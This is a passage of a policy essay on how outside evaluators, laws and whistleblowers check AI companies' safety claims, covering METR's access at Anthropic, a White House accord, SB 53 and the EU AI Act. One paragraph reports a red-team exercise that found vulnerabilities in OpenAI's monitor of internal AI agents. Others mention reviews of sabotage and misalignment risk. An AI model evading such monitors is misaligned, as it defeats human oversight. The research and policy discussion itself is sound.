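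### How the terms of access have changed

A company and its evaluator negotiate the terms of each review, and those terms can improve quickly. METR based its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on redacted and unredacted drafts that Anthropic shared, along with other material. METR said at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

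An evaluator with limited access can still publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated research. Much of the criticism concerned a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. A reader could make some of these criticisms from a published report, but few have the time or background.

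As late as 20 October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto a METR publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an older agreement that let the company block their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can matter, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks. If companies blocked the most critical third of reviews, the published ones would be more favorable than the full set, and readers could correct for this only if they knew how many reviews had taken place.

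Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, warning that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests. Nobody has repeated METR's study, whereas Duflo and colleagues could measure dishonesty in Gujarat only because a second team repeated the auditors' readings.

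Anthropic writes that evaluators should have expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Besides METR, it has chosen SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. A rule against holding equity does not cover Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, under which Accenture trains its consultants to use Claude in work for clients.

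The November study comes closest to level 2 of the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, since METR interviewed staff and read internal records but had to trust that the company was not hiding anything. The higher levels require a checker who can look for undeclared activity, which METR could not do because Anthropic had the right to decline requests.

According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a summary on a news aggregator, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published.

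One employee each from METR and the research group Redwood Research took part in a three-week attempt to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. A short second visit would be enough to check the patches.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

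On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The commitments are voluntary and, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

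*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, Axios, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration calls the accord "morally binding", and federal legislation could follow, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

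The first deadline is easy to verify, because a company either has a contract with an auditor or it doesn't. But it covers only hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Companies will also choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are settled, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it has to test. Since the accord sets no penalty, a company that missed both dates would lose only reputation and perhaps some goodwill in Washington. That goodwill may matter a lot to companies that sell to the government.

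The accord also leaves open who decides that an auditor is qualified. In the United States, a public board has registered and inspected the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but AI auditors have no equivalent. If any firm can call itself an AI auditor, a company can hire a lenient one and still fully meet its commitment, as plants in Gujarat did. This objection is sound, even though firms that sell assurance have a commercial reason to raise it, because accreditation would send them business and keep cheaper competitors out. Lizzeri's model of certifiers suggests that whoever accredits AI auditors should also specify what those auditors must publish.

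Another objection is that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Cotra (2026), whose employer could gain from more auditing, raises this worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that took decades to write. Without comparable rules, an AI auditor who finds that a company followed its own vague policy has confirmed very little.

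This objection is stronger against some audits than others. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to check whether a company ran the tests it reported, how many people work on safety, or whether an unreleased model was in use on a particular date. METR's finding about the August report was of this kind, since it came from comparing two documents. Cotra's point applies fully to the question of whether a model is safe.

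### What the law requires

Laws can force a company to publish things and can punish it for false statements.

| Law | What companies must publish | Largest fine for false statements | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | $1 million per violation | Not required, though reports must describe the role of outside evaluators |
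| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not required |
| The EU's AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to limit risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator | The code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |

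Unlike an index, SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can also be fined for not following their own frameworks. A promise in a framework therefore has some legal force in California that the same promise in a blog post may lack.

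The company can still rewrite the framework. If it makes a material change, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes a secret breach riskier, but the easiest way out of an inconvenient pledge is still to withdraw it. The law would have allowed Anthropic to remove its promise to pause, and would have required the explanation that Anthropic gave.

SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR had similar terms at Anthropic, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone independent to read the unredacted version. The state's attorney general could still obtain it in a later investigation.

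Some information goes only to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. These reports cover the internal use of unreleased models, which indices have the least information about. Because the reports aren't public, indices can't include them in their scores, and a candid company would look the same to the public as a careless one.

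Illinois SB 315 goes further than the other two state laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A yearly audit makes it harder for a company to invite checkers only when it expects a good result. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, it has the same incentives as the Gujarat plants had before the reform. A state could improve on this cheaply by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of the first auditor's work.

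The fines in American law are small. If the chance of detection were 10%, even New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations would deter only lies that gain a company up to $300,000. An attorney general might treat each false document as a separate violation, which would multiply the fine, but probably not by enough. For companies with billions in revenue, the publicity from a lawsuit and the risk that shareholders sue over the same statement are likely to matter more than the fines.

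European fines can be much larger. A company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could owe up to $600 million, which at the same 10% chance of detection would deter lies worth up to $60 million to the company. But the European fine in the table is for misleading the European Commission's AI Office when it formally asks for information. It does not cover misleading blog posts, which SB 53 can punish, so the European rules protect the regulator from misleading information better than they protect the public.

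The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each such model. They need independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, so companies might often use the second exception. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

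Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. On paper, this is the only check in the table where someone other than the company chooses the checker, decides what the checker sees and can act on a bad finding. How well it works will depend on how often the AI Office uses these powers and whether it can hire people who understand the models as well as METR's staff do.

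Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would each create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models, but none is law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

### Employees as checkers

A weakness of all the outside checks in the United States is that somebody has to know where to look. An employee who helped run a test already knows the result. She doesn't need the company's consent to see the evidence, and the company did not choose her for being a lenient checker.

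Employees can be an important check on companies, as financial fraud shows. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and 10% for auditors, who had professional access to the accounts and a legal duty to check them.

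The chance that a whistleblower reports a false claim rises with the number of people who know about it. Suppose each of them has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If two people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%. If 20 people know, it is 64%. Whistleblower protection that doubled each person's chance to 10% would raise these figures to 19% and 88%. In reality, employees' decisions are not independent. They see what happened to the last person who spoke up, so one visible case of retaliation could make all of them less likely to report.

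A company can also deliberately lower the chances that insiders speak out. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Former employees' silence before then was poor evidence that they had no criticisms. The check still worked in this case, since outsiders learned about the agreements from people who had seen them.

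SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover an engineer who works on training speed and notices a problem, and it doesn't cover calls to journalists. California's older labour law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. Because SB 53 made false safety statements illegal, ordinary employees are also protected when they report one to the government. This may matter more than SB 53's fines.

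The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Financial rewards can strengthen employees' incentive to report wrongdoing. In American health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can collect a share of the money it recovers, Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The SEC runs a similar scheme for securities violations and pays 10% to 30% of penalties that exceed $1 million. An employee of a publicly traded AI company could qualify by proving that its filings misled investors about safety. No comparable reward exists for exposing a danger to the public if investors were not misled, although safety frameworks mainly address such dangers.

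Whistleblowers are an imperfect check. They may misunderstand what they saw or hold a grudge, and many cannot take documents with them without breaking the law. A regulator who receives a complaint needs a way to test it, such as looking for unexplained gaps in computing records or reading the unredacted documents that SB 53 requires companies to keep for five years. The teams that run the most sensitive tests are also small. If only three people know a result, the company can easily guess who reported it, so an anonymous channel gives them little protection.
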